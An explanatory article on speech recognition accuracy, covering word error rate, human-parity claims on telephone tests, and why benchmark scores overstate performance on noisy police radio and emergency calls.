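# Speech recognition on noisy, degraded and emotional real-world audio

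## How speech recognisers work and how their errors are counted

A speech recogniser is a computer program that turns recorded or live speech into text. Engineers call the field automatic speech recognition, or ASR. People use recognisers to write captions, take dictation and draft minutes. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that health services, probation offices and police forces increasingly use them too. The best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public website that ranks recognisers on a fixed collection of recordings, now make about 4.4 errors per hundred words.

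A police department or an emergency call centre that connects such a recogniser to its own audio may get far more than four or five errors per hundred words. For *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (2024), researchers at the University of Chicago and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago tested recognisers on Chicago police radio. They used several of them as released, with no training on audio of that kind, and counted between 48 and 57 errors per hundred words. Some of that gap comes from the sound, some from the vocabulary, and some from how researchers count errors and what they count them against.

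### From sound to text

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, which a computer stores as a list of numbers called the waveform. Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022 and that many later studies test, takes 16,000 of these numbers per second of sound. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains that the software then cuts the sound into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each window in 80 frequency bands. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side, frequency along the other, and loudness in the cells. Thirty seconds of speech fill 3,000 columns of 80 numbers. A telephone or radio link that strips out high frequencies leaves the upper rows nearly empty, and background noise fills cells that would otherwise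 show a pause.

A neural network called the encoder converts this grid into a shorter sequence of number lists. Whisper's encoder produces one list for every 20 milliseconds of audio. Each list describes the sound at that moment, taking into account the sound around it. A decoder turns the sequence into letters or pieces of words. Older recognisers had separate parts for speech sounds, pronunciation and word order, but most current ones are a single network. Engineers train it by adjusting its internal weights until its output matches human transcripts. OpenAI trained the first Whisper models on 680,000 hours of audio that it found online with transcripts.

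### Four ways of producing words

Recognisers differ most in the decoder. The simplest design is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each time step the network picks one letter or a "blank", and a fixed rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, illustrate it with the word "see". Over ten steps the network might produce s – – e e – e e – –, which collapses to s, e, e; the blank in the middle keeps the two e's apart. Many other ten-step paths collapse to the same word, so the probability of a transcript is the sum over all of them:

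P(transcript | audio) = Σ over paths Π over steps P(symbol at step t | encoder output at step t)

The product means that the choice at one step takes no account of the letters chosen at other steps. According to *Recent Advances in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2021), this is the most criticised feature of CTC, though a modern encoder reduces its effect by mixing information from the whole utterance into every step.

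A transducer adds a small second network that takes in the text written so far. At each time step, the transducer can write no symbols, one or several, and a blank moves it on to the next step. CTC models and transducers both process audio from left to right, so with a suitable encoder they can produce text while someone is still talking, which matters on a live radio channel.

Whisper is an encoder-decoder model. Before writing each word piece, its decoder assigns a weight to every position in the encoder's output (a calculation known as attention), adds up the weighted positions, and combines the sum with the words already written. It stops when it produces an end-of-text symbol. It doesn't have to move steadily through the recording or account for every stretch of sound, and in its basic form it needs the whole segment before it can start. Prabhavalkar and colleagues cite experiments in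 which this freedom made attention models do very poorly on long or noisy utterances, while CTC models did better. Those experiments predate Whisper and used far less training data, so they show a tendency of the design but don't predict how any current product will behave.

In the fourth family, the decoder is a large language model (LLM), a network already trained on huge amounts of written text. Papers differ on which decoders belong in this family. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) builds two recognisers on the same kind of encoder, one with a single CTC layer on top and one with a decoder of the type found in language models, and calls the second "LLM-ASR". *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reserves the LLM label for decoders that were first trained on text and can work alone as language models.

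By March 2026, six of the ten most accurate systems on the leaderboard used language-model decoders. The most accurate system, an encoder-decoder from Cohere, averaged 5.42 errors per hundred words. The best transducer-type model ranked tenth with 6.05, but it ran at about 3,400 times the speed of speech, while the language-model systems above it ran at roughly 150 to 420 times. The best CTC model ranked 34th.

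A decoder that takes its own earlier words as input learns a strong language prior, which is an estimate of what people are likely to say, independent of the recording. This often helps when the audio is faint or ambiguous, but it can also make the decoder produce words that the audio does not support. During development, Radford and colleagues found that Whisper wrote plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking, because many of its training transcripts included speakers' names. They fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without those names.

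### Word error rate

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). It compares the recogniser's output with a reference transcript, a text that a human has made of the same audio. Scoring software lines up the two texts so that as few edits as possible turn one into the other, then counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

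WER = (S + D + I) / N

Take a police transmission, "unit fourteen twelve on scene at kedzie", which a recogniser renders as "unit forty twelve on the scene at".

| Reference | unit | fourteen | twelve | on | – | scene | at | kedzie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | unit | forty | twelve | on | the | scene | at | – |
| Error | | substitution | | | insertion | | | deletion |

The reference has seven words and the output has three errors, so the WER is 3/7, or 42.9%. In Chicago, "fourteen twelve" identifies the unit that patrols beat 1412, and Kedzie is a street. WER gives the loss of either the same weight as a stray "the", so two transcripts with the same WER can cause very different amounts of harm.

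Because N counts only the words in the reference, insertions can push the rate above 100%. If an officer says "ten four" and the output reads "and then for the", there are two substitutions and two insertions against two spoken words, which gives an error rate of 200%. A single confusion between similar sounds can also count as several errors. Harrington and colleagues found "summer's" transcribed as "some of us", which standard scoring counts as three errors.

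The total also hides what kind of mistakes a recogniser makes. On the Chicago recordings, three off-the-shelf recognisers from different families had almost the same WER:

| Recogniser | Family | Substituted | Deleted | Inserted | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | encoder-decoder | 26.2% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 51.4% |
| NeMo Conformer, 120 million parameters | CTC | 27.7% | 19.4% | 4.4% | 51.5% |
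| Parakeet, 1.2 billion parameters | transducer | 19.9% | 28.1% | 2.8% | 50.8% |

The transducer dropped more than a quarter of the words. Whisper dropped far fewer and added five times as many. A dispatcher reading the three transcripts would therefore face quite different problems. The models also had different training data, so decoder design probably doesn't fully explain these differences.

### When two spellings are the same word

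WER compares written words, so it penalises differences that no listener would call mistakes. In the Chicago study, one of the most common errors counted against a recogniser the researchers built for police radio was writing "zero" where the reference had "oh". Off-the-shelf models often transcribed "four" as "for". Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* that one public test always has "Mr" and another always has "Mister", so a recogniser with one fixed spelling is penalised on one of them.

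Researchers therefore normalise both texts before scoring. They strip capitals and punctuation, convert numbers to one format, settle on one spelling and usually delete fillers such as "um". On several datasets, Radford and colleagues saw normalising cut WER by as much as half. They had developed their normaliser alongside Whisper, so they also checked whether it favoured Whisper. On most datasets it lowered error rates about as much as an independent normaliser did, but on three, two of them telephone conversations, it lowered Whisper's noticeably more. Normalising can also add errors. On police radio, Whisper's most frequent confusions were "twenty" where the officer said "two" and "thirty" where the officer said "three". That pattern would arise if Whisper wrote "23" for "two three" and the normalising software then spelled it out as "twenty three".

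Rules of this kind remove only part of the problem, because human transcribers differ in style. *Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024) scored one set of output from OpenAI's transcription service on 16 hours of podcasts. The WER was 11.21% against a word-for-word human transcript, and 9.23% after all the clean-up rules tested were applied. It fell to 5.45% when the output could match either that transcript or a second, lightly edited one wherever the two differed. Accepting more wordings can only lower the score, and this method accepts some combinations that neither human wrote. But the WER was lower still, at 4.43%, on the passages where both humans agreed. A difference of a few points between two published scores may therefore come more from the transcripts and the clean-up than from the recognisers.

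### Noise levels and the standard tests

Researchers describe noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the speech relative to that of the noise, in decibels. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, at 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at 20 dB it has a hundred times. Below 0 dB the noise is stronger. A conversation in a quiet living room has an SNR of roughly 20 dB or more. Across a table in a packed pub it may be close to 0 dB, and next to a siren it can be negative. SNR does not measure echo or the damage from a radio link, and it does not distinguish a steady hiss from other people's voices.

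The best-known public tests contain very different kinds of speech. Radford and colleagues reported the scores below for one recogniser, Whisper large-v2, used off the shelf with the same normaliser throughout.

| Test | Content | WER |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, "clean" part | volunteers reading audiobooks aloud | 2.7% |
| LibriSpeech, "other" part | the same, with harder recordings | 5.2% |
| VoxPopuli (English) | speeches in the European Parliament | 7.3% |
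| Switchboard | telephone calls between strangers on a set topic | 13.8% |
| CallHome | telephone calls between friends and relatives | 17.6% |
| AMI, headset microphones | meetings | 16.9% |
| AMI, one distant microphone | the same meetings from across the room | 36.4% |
| CHiME-6 | dinner parties in people's homes | 25.5% |

The same recogniser's error rate rises more than tenfold from audiobooks to the distant microphone. On Chicago police radio, the model had a WER of 57.4%, although that study cleaned up the text differently. The leaderboard's average English WER of 4 or 5% comes from mostly orderly speech: audiobooks, parliamentary speeches, meetings, company earnings calls, talks, podcasts and online video. It includes no radio traffic or emergency calls.

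### Measuring human accuracy

Whether a WER of 25% is poor depends on how well a person would do on the same recording. Nobody has a perfect record of what people said, so researchers score one person's transcript against another's. The resulting WER, called transcriber disagreement, is a rough measure of human accuracy and depends heavily on how much effort the transcribers make. For telephone conversations, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) cites disagreement of 4.1 to 4.5% between very careful transcribers and 9.6% between quick ones. Disagreement also varies with the kind of speech. Glenn, Strassel and colleagues (2010) found that transcripts of planned speech agree more than transcripts of spontaneous speech.

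Two studies measured human error on the same recordings and got different results. For *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) added the Switchboard and CallHome tests to Microsoft's weekly transcription work without comment. The professionals' transcripts differed from the official reference by 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) used three transcribers with good records and a fourth to check their work. The best of the three reached 5.1% and 6.8%. Human parity, the claim that a recogniser's error rate on a test equals that of human transcribers, therefore depends on which transcribers are used for comparison.

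Disagreement between transcripts also differs from error against the truth. If two transcripts differ in 26 places per hundred words, and only one wording can be right in each place, they contain at least 26 errors between them, so the worse one has at least 13. The better one might be perfect. Both might also contain many more errors, since two people who write down the same wrong street name count as agreeing. Differences in style, by contrast, make transcribers look less accurate than they are.

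Reference transcripts also contain errors. Lebryk and colleagues found that four recognisers all contradicted the VoxPopuli reference in the same way on about 3% of the words and in 40% of the clips. Human annotations confirmed the recognisers' version in 93% of these cases. A flawless transcript of VoxPopuli would therefore get a WER of around 3%. Scoring usually excludes speech that no human can make out. Harrington and colleagues left 69 unintelligible passages out of their analysis, although the recogniser had produced words for 57 of them.

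On the Chicago police recordings, professional transcribers had a median disagreement of 25.9% with their colleagues, and the other transcribers had one of 28.9%. About 13% of the transmissions contained speech that a transcriber had marked as unintelligible. Off-the-shelf recognisers did much worse than the transcribers, with error rates of around 50%, but the transcribers had an advantage. They worked through long stretches of audio and could use what came before, while the recognisers received each transmission alone.

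## The case that machines now recognise speech as well as people

In October 2016, researchers at Microsoft announced that their recogniser had matched professional transcribers on telephone conversations. Some people think such results carry over to harder audio. They argue that recognisers caught up with people on ordinary speech years ago, and that the newest ones learn from such varied audio that they can cope with recordings unlike those in any single test. People also do badly on bad audio, so on this view a recogniser on a police channel should do about as well as a person listening to the same channel.

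### The telephone tests of 2016 and 2017

Xiong and colleagues used a test set from 2000 with two halves, Switchboard and CallHome, of about 21,000 words each. Their recogniser had a word error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard, against 5.9% for the transcribers, and 11.0% on CallHome, against 11.3%. The Switchboard difference comes to about 20 words. Stolcke and Droppo, two members of the same team, later reported that they found no significant difference between the two sets of scores using the usual tests. The recogniser combined several neural networks, which individually had error rates between 6.4% and 7.7% on Switchboard.

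For the human benchmark, one transcriber wrote each passage from scratch and a second listened again and corrected it. Like the recogniser, they worked from short segments of one side of the call at a time, which kept the voices apart but hid the other half of the conversation. The team chose routine work to measure how professionals ordinarily perform. Until then, researchers had widely quoted a human error rate of 4% that came from a "personal communication" with no data attached.

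The machine's mistakes also resembled human ones. The recogniser and the human transcribers both mostly dropped, added or swapped short words such as "I", "it" and "and". The main exception was that the recogniser often mistook "uh", which speakers use to keep their turn, for "uh-huh", which tells the other person to go on. At a conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors a human and a machine transcript of the same utterance beside the correct text and asked which was which. The visitors got 188 of 353 right, or 53%, close to chance. They saw only the text, and nobody asked them which errors would have mattered to the people on the phone.

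Saon and colleagues at IBM thought Microsoft's human error rate was high and commissioned a more careful measurement. Their transcribers had studied the rules behind the official reference. They spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio, and a senior colleague then spent up to two more hours checking their work.

| Who transcribed | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professional transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
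| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On Switchboard, IBM's recogniser made fewer errors than one of the three transcribers and slightly more than the other two, after their transcripts had been checked. On CallHome, all three beat it easily even before the check, and it made about 50% more errors than the best of them. Saon and colleagues concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. They gave two reasons. 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appeared in the training data, and nearly all of that data came from calls between strangers, who speak more formally than the friends and relatives on CallHome.

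Stolcke and Droppo tested whether their recogniser did better on speakers it had been trained on. Its error rate was 7.5% on the four speakers missing from its training data and 5.9% on the rest. But the human transcribers, who had trained on none of the speakers, showed almost the same gap, 7.7% against 6.0%, so the four were probably harder to understand. Four speakers is a tiny sample, but the result weakens the suspicion that the recogniser outperformed people because it had been trained on some of the same voices.

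The human error rates that Microsoft and IBM measured on CallHome differ by more than four points. One likely cause is that IBM's transcribers could listen to the whole conversation for context. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times.

### How careful should the human be?

Sceptics can object that parity depends on comparing machines with people who don't try very hard. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), a group at the University of Pennsylvania that produces speech collections for research, had measured the effect of extra effort. Two sets of its annotators independently transcribed the same 36 telephone calls, using a careful procedure that took 30 or more hours of labour per hour of audio. Cieri (2006) reports in *What is Quality?* that their transcripts differed by 4.1% or 4.5%, depending on which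 one served as the reference. Quick transcripts by the LDC and transcripts from a commercial firm differed from the careful ones by 6.2 to 6.6%, well below the 9.6% that Stolcke and Droppo cite for quick work.

Microsoft and IBM used different calls, so the comparison is rough, but both companies' Switchboard scores fall between those for careful and ordinary human transcription.

Stolcke and Droppo reply that measured human accuracy depends on how much effort goes into the transcription. IBM's procedure already involved 12 to 18 passes through the audio, and a company could go further by hiring more transcribers or letting them settle their disagreements together. Because there is no natural place to stop, they argue, it makes sense to compare a recogniser with the standard of work that the industry normally delivers.

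Those who argue for parity can also point to the LDC data. Many of the disagreements that Cieri examined involved half-finished words, fillers and restarts, which often have no clear correct transcription. Leaving out word fragments and fillers lowered the disagreement by 1.5 points. A one-point gap between a machine and a person on casual conversation may therefore reflect differences in how they write down stumbles as much as differences in how well they hear.

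This is a good reply for a business choosing between a recogniser and a transcription firm. It does not show that machines match people on CallHome, where IBM's transcribers beat both recognisers with their first drafts. Police dispatchers usually hear a transmission once, as it happens, but they know the streets, the units and what the last caller said. Neither company measured people working under those conditions.

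### The argument from scale

The telephone recognisers had trained on about 2,000 hours of calls much like those in the Switchboard test. Radford and colleagues argued in 2022 that this kind of comparison measures different abilities in people and machines. A person has usually had no practice on the test collection, so their score shows how well they transcribe unfamiliar recordings. A recogniser trained on thousands of similar recordings is tested only on how well it transcribes more recordings of that kind.

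Results on LibriSpeech, a test made from audiobooks, support the claim that machines now recognise speech as well as people. In 2015 Baidu's Deep Speech 2 had a word error rate of 5.3% on the cleaner part of the test, compared with 5.8% for people, and by 2022 the best system had reached 1.4%. But recognisers trained on LibriSpeech that matched or beat a person on it made roughly twice as many errors as that person on other collections of speech.

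Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of speech from many kinds of rooms, microphones, speakers and languages. Earlier researchers had pooled seven existing collections into 5,140 hours of transcribed speech. OpenAI tested Whisper on public collections without first training it on the training recordings from those collections. To isolate the effect of varied training data, the researchers compared Whisper with a version of another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, that had learned transcription from LibriSpeech. The two had identical scores on clean audiobooks.

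| Test | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, "clean" part | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Switchboard | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| CallHome | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| CHiME-6 dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| AMI meetings, distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |

Across all the other collections, Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average. This is strong evidence that performance on easy speech is a poor guide to performance on hard speech, and that broad training helps a great deal. It is weaker evidence that machines match people, because Whisper's error rates on the two telephone tests are far above any of the human error rates from 2016 and 2017, although differences in how the researchers cleaned up the text account for part of the gap.

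In 2022 Whisper, an off-the-shelf recogniser, nearly equalled paid professionals on everyday recordings. Radford and colleagues sent 25 recordings of broadcasts, telephone and internet calls, and meetings to five professional transcription services. Four used only human transcribers, and their transcripts were better than Whisper's by a fraction of a percentage point. The fifth gave its transcribers computer assistance and beat Whisper by 1.15 points. The set was small, however, and included no two-way radio or emergency calls.

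Radford and colleagues also trained smaller versions of Whisper on parts of the data. With about 3,400 hours, the average error rate on English tests was 30.5%. It fell to 14.4% with 13,600 hours and to 10.9% with 54,500, but the full 680,000 hours lowered it only to 9.9%. They suggest that the gains may have shrunk because the model was approaching human accuracy, or because it needed to be larger and train for longer. The gains could also have shrunk if most of the added hours resembled the earlier ones, in which case adding more podcasts and lectures would do little to improve accuracy on a kind of audio that people rarely transcribe and post online.

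### The scores in 2026

Recognisers have improved considerably since then. In the Open ASR Leaderboard results of March 2026, Srivastav and colleagues compared 86 open models and commercial services. A later version of Whisper, large-v3, had an average error rate of 7.44% on short English clips. The leading system, from Cohere, made 27% fewer errors than Whisper, and Zoom's commercial recogniser almost matched it at 5.47%. Microsoft's Phi-4, which also handles text and images, scored 6.02%.

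The order changes on recordings longer than 30 seconds, which include full earnings calls, talks and interviews:

| System | Short clips | Long recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | 6.21% | 8.34% |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | 6.91% | 8.80% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% |

Commercial services took the top four places on the long recordings. Srivastav and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the companies may have tuned their systems for recordings like these.

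The short-clip record has fallen several times since March. According to gmagazine, IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 reached 5.33% five weeks after Cohere's release, and two other models, ARK-ASR-3B and MOSS-Transcribe-preview-2B, then scored lower. The best average is now about 4.4%. Some major products are missing from these comparisons. Codesota's *Word error rate, ranked* included Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe among the current systems in October 2026 but had no score for it.

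Whisper was within a point or so of professional transcribers in 2022, and today's best systems make far fewer errors than a later Whisper. Supporters of parity can infer that these systems should now beat ordinary professional work on everyday recordings. This inference is reasonable and probably correct for podcasts, meetings and business calls with decent sound. But the leaderboard has no human scores, and its 4.4% should not be compared with the LDC's 4.1% because the two numbers come from different kinds of speech.

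### From public tests to police radio

To get from these scores to a police channel or an emergency line, the argument needs three premises.

One claim is that recognisers match people across many kinds of speech, not just on a favourite test. The range of speech on the leaderboard supports this, as does Whisper's near-tie with the transcription services. Critics dispute what the scores measure. Lebryk and colleagues found that several of the highest-scoring open models reproduce mistakes in a test's reference transcripts even where the audio contradicts them. If part of the recent progress comes from reproducing such mistakes, that part will not improve recognition of audio from a different channel.

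The argument also assumes that the training audio was varied enough to prepare a recogniser for conditions that its makers never tested. The best support for this comes from Whisper's results on dinner parties and distant microphones, and from an experiment in which Radford and colleagues added pub noise to audiobooks. Several recognisers beat Whisper when the noise was faint, but it did better than all 14 rivals once the signal-to-noise ratio fell below 10 dB. The dispute is over domain mismatch, meaning differences in sound, vocabulary or manner of speaking between the training audio and the audio in use. Police radio combines a narrow, distorted channel with unit numbers and codes, and emergency callers may be screaming or crying. Radford and colleagues break their training data down by language but not by type of recording, so nobody outside OpenAI can check how much of it resembled these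 calls and transmissions. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) report in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* that accents, emotion, noise and conversation still expose failures that established tests on clean speech miss.

Finally, the argument relies on people failing on the same audio as machines. In the Microsoft data, the machine and the human transcribers tended to make more errors on the same speakers. Stolcke and Droppo measured a correlation between the two error rates of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. However, these were all ordinary telephone calls, and a correlation doesn't show that people and machines do equally badly. Listening tests that use the same noisy recordings for both are needed to show whether machines lose more accuracy than people as the sound gets worse.

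The Chicago police recordings bear on both of these last assumptions. People found them hard to transcribe, but off-the-shelf recognisers did much worse, though without the context that the transcribers had. Further training on police audio brought recognisers much closer to the human level, which suggests that a shortage of suitable examples had limited them more than an inability to learn. Supporters of parity can fairly cite this result, but they then have to give up the claim that a recogniser trained on enough varied audio will work on a police channel without tuning.

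## The case that benchmark scores do not carry over, and the case for retraining

Two groups reject the argument that good scores on public benchmarks predict good transcripts of police radio or emergency calls. Sceptics hold that the benchmarks leave out the conditions that make such audio hard to transcribe, so the scores overstate how well speech recognisers will do in use. Advocates of retraining hold that a recogniser has no general accuracy, because it does well on audio that resembles its training data and badly on audio that doesn't. They propose fine-tuning, which means training a released recogniser further on transcribed recordings of the kind it will be used on.

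### Real customer calls

The much-cited sceptical paper *WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) tested three commercial recognisers on 50 real calls to customer service lines. The paper came mostly from staff at Avaya, which sells telephone systems. The calls concerned travel bookings, finance, insurance and telephone contracts, and two professionals transcribed them. Where a vendor offered a version for telephone audio, the team used it.

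| Recogniser | Customer calls | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 11.5% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 10.2% | 15.9% |

The best published error rates at the time were about 5% on Switchboard and 9% on CallHome, so the commercial products made roughly twice as many errors on the same public recordings. Szymański and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. Researchers usually cut the test audio into utterances beforehand, whereas the products received five-minute stretches and had to detect the speech themselves. Research systems also used language models built from the transcripts of the collection they were tested on.

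All three products made at least 50% more errors on the customer calls than on Switchboard. But their CallHome scores were within a point of their scores on the customer calls, so a buyer could have used CallHome, a public test then twenty years old, to predict their performance well. The study is therefore better evidence against relying on the easiest tests than against public tests in general.

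It is also small, with 2.2 hours of speech, and nobody can repeat it because legal restrictions kept the recordings and product names secret. A newer public collection, *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), avoids that problem by using role-played calls, recorded in 14 English accents, but its speakers are not real customers with real complaints.

### What one test predicts about another

To examine how well scores on one kind of speech predict scores on another, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues at Facebook trained the same network design separately on five public speech collections and tested each model on all five (*Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, 2020). The model trained on audiobooks had an error rate of 2.7% on clean audiobooks and 27.6% on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls. The model trained on telephone calls had an error rate of 6.9% on Switchboard and 14.4% on the clean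 audiobooks. A model trained on all five collections did slightly better than either of them on its own kind of speech, with error rates of 2.5% on the clean audiobooks and 5.8% on Switchboard.

The team then tried the models on Facebook's own collection of social media videos. Scores on TED-LIUM, a test made from recorded talks, explained about 90% of the variation between models on the videos, compared with about 20% for Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud. LibriSpeech, the clean audiobook test, added nothing to a forecast that combined all the tests. The team had only a handful of models to compare, and online videos are still very different from two-way radio. But the result supports the sceptics about LibriSpeech and suggests that a well-chosen set of public tests can predict performance on some real audio.

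Whisper large-v2's 2022 scores show the same drop from audiobooks to harder speech. The meeting results are the most informative because Radford and colleagues tested the same meetings with two kinds of microphone. Errors more than doubled when the audio came from a microphone across the room instead of headsets.

### What newer recognisers do

Recognisers have improved a great deal since then, but they still make more errors on spontaneous speech than on read speech. Harrington and colleagues report that the top system on the Open ASR Leaderboard in 2026 makes about 2 errors per hundred words on read speech and 5 to 12 on spontaneous speech.

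*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recognisers, including Whisper large-v3, GPT-4o Transcribe and Gemini 3 Pro. It used recordings of real speakers and degraded the audio in one controlled way at a time. The table gives the average English error rates.

| Damage to the recording | Read sentences | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Mobile phone codec (GSM) | 5.2% | 22.9% |
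| Landline codec (G.711) | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Echo | 9.5% | 31.9% |
| Clipping, as from an overloaded microphone | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Short gaps filled with noise | 6.7% | 87.6% |

The error rate was higher on undamaged conversation than on read sentences with any type of damage. Noise gaps between stretches of speech, totalling at most two seconds, more than quadrupled the average error rate on conversation, though one or two recognisers that kept inserting words during the noise may account for much of that average. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate, averaged over four languages, was 3.8% on clean read sentences and 61.2% on conversations with noise gaps. Human annotators had an error rate of 4.7% on samples from the benchmark, which suggests that most of the speech was still intelligible, but that figure combines all the conditions and doesn't show how people did on recordings with noise gaps.

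Noise can also change which system is best. *Mega-ASR* (Xie, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates on recordings with added noise. When the speech was 15 dB stronger than the noise, Qwen2.5-Omni had the lowest error rate of the existing systems, 0.9%. When speech and noise were equally strong (0 dB), its error rate was 54.9%, more than twice Qwen3-ASR's 24.0%. GPT-4o Transcribe's error rate rose from 2.6% to 62.4% between the same two conditions.

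*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar reversal in a task that follows recognition, judging whether a spoken sentence is positive or negative. Gemini was 2.0 points more accurate than a pipeline built on Whisper on clean audio, but 5.6 points less accurate when other voices were as loud as the speaker.

Companies have released newer recognisers since these tests, so the exact error rates are probably out of date. The reversals in ranking are harder to dismiss, and they mean a buyer can't assume that the most accurate recogniser on clean speech will also be the most accurate on a noisy channel.

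### How noise produces fluent mistakes

Probability theory helps explain why these errors often look like ordinary sentences. A recogniser looks for the words that are most probable given the sound. By Bayes' theorem,

P(words | sound) = P(sound | words) × P(words) / P(sound)

The best transcript maximises P(sound | words) × P(words), which *Right Label Context in End-to-End Training of Time-Synchronous ASR Models* (2025) gives as the standard decision rule. The first factor measures how well the words explain the sound, and the second is the language prior. P(sound) is left out because it is the same for every candidate transcript and so can't affect the choice.

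Suppose someone phones an emergency line and says "he has a knife". The recogniser compares this with "he has a wife", which in this made-up example is nine times as common in its training transcripts.

| | "he has a knife" | "he has a wife" |
|---|---|---|
| P(words) | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| Clear line: P(sound \| words) | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Clear line: product | **0.00060** | 0.00018 |
| Noisy line: P(sound \| words) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
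| Noisy line: product | 0.00030 | **0.00180** |

On the clear line, the sound favours "knife" by 30 to 1, which is enough to overcome the 9 to 1 prior for "wife". When noise masks the first consonant, the sound favours "knife" by only 3 to 2, so "wife" becomes six times as probable and the recogniser writes that instead. If the noise removed the difference altogether, "wife" would be nine times as probable, based on the prior alone. In each case, the dispatcher sees a normal English sentence with nothing to mark it as a guess.

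A speech recognizer's prior, its expectation of which words are likely, usually helps because people mostly say likely things. *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors* (2025) examined slips of the tongue with WhisperX, a tool built on Whisper. WhisperX wrote the intended word more often when the speaker broke off partway through the wrong word than when the speaker finished it. The paper suggests that a partial word gives less evidence for the mistake, so context has more influence. A prior becomes dangerous when what was actually said is unusual compared with the training data, as much of what people say to the police is.

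### Does this describe a single network?

The formula fits older recognisers best, because they had a separate component for each factor. Prabhavalkar and colleagues explain that a modern end-to-end network handles the whole task and need not have separate parts for sound and language. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues point out in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) that Bayes' theorem still applies to such a network's output. But the same weights determine both factors, so engineers can't simply replace the language part.

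Meng and colleagues use the term "internal language model" for the prior that a network learns from its training transcripts. They estimate it by setting the signal from the audio to zero and recording which words the network still predicts. The formula therefore describes the trade-off between the audio and the prior, but not how the software is built.

Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Beyond Transcription*. They generated 700 sentences with a synthetic voice, each containing an unlikely word that sounds like a likely one, such as "white lice" for "white rice". Whisper large-v3 wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 cases. Qwen2-Audio, which connects Whisper's encoder to a large language model, did so in 251.

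The researchers then reran the sentences that had been transcribed wrongly, mixing in internal signals recorded while the network processed white noise. When they did this in Whisper's encoder, they recovered the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases. The encoder is supposed to handle sound, so this suggests that expectations about wording influence it too. Some of the recoveries may be luck, because the researchers tried many places in the network. The sentences were also designed to cause errors and had no added noise. They show that expectations about wording can override clear audio, but not how quickly the influence of those expectations grows as the sound gets worse.

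A stronger language component can improve a recogniser's average score while making it invent words more often. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports on recognisers built around language models of three sizes. From the smallest to the largest, the word error rate on clean audiobooks fell from 6.6% to 4.7%, while the paper's measure of invented words rose by almost half. In a basic version of the smallest recogniser, the decoder gave almost no weight to the audio when it invented words. The reported invention rates are higher than the insertion rates, which the paper's own definition doesn't allow, so only the direction of the change is informative.

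### Accuracy as a match between system and audio

Advocates of retraining can use the same example. Among calls to an emergency line, "he has a knife" might be twice as common as "he has a wife". With that prior, the recogniser would get the noisy call right, favouring "knife" by 3 to 1. Training on noisy calls could also improve the first factor, because the network would learn how "knife" sounds on a bad line. On this view, 2.7% on audiobooks and 50% on police radio are both true measurements that differ because of domain mismatch, and neither is the recogniser's real accuracy.

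Retraining removes some errors but introduces others. If a caller said "he has a wife" on an equally noisy line, the retrained system would transcribe "wife" as "knife", because its new prior favours "knife" by 2 to 1 and the sound favours "wife" by only 3 to 2.

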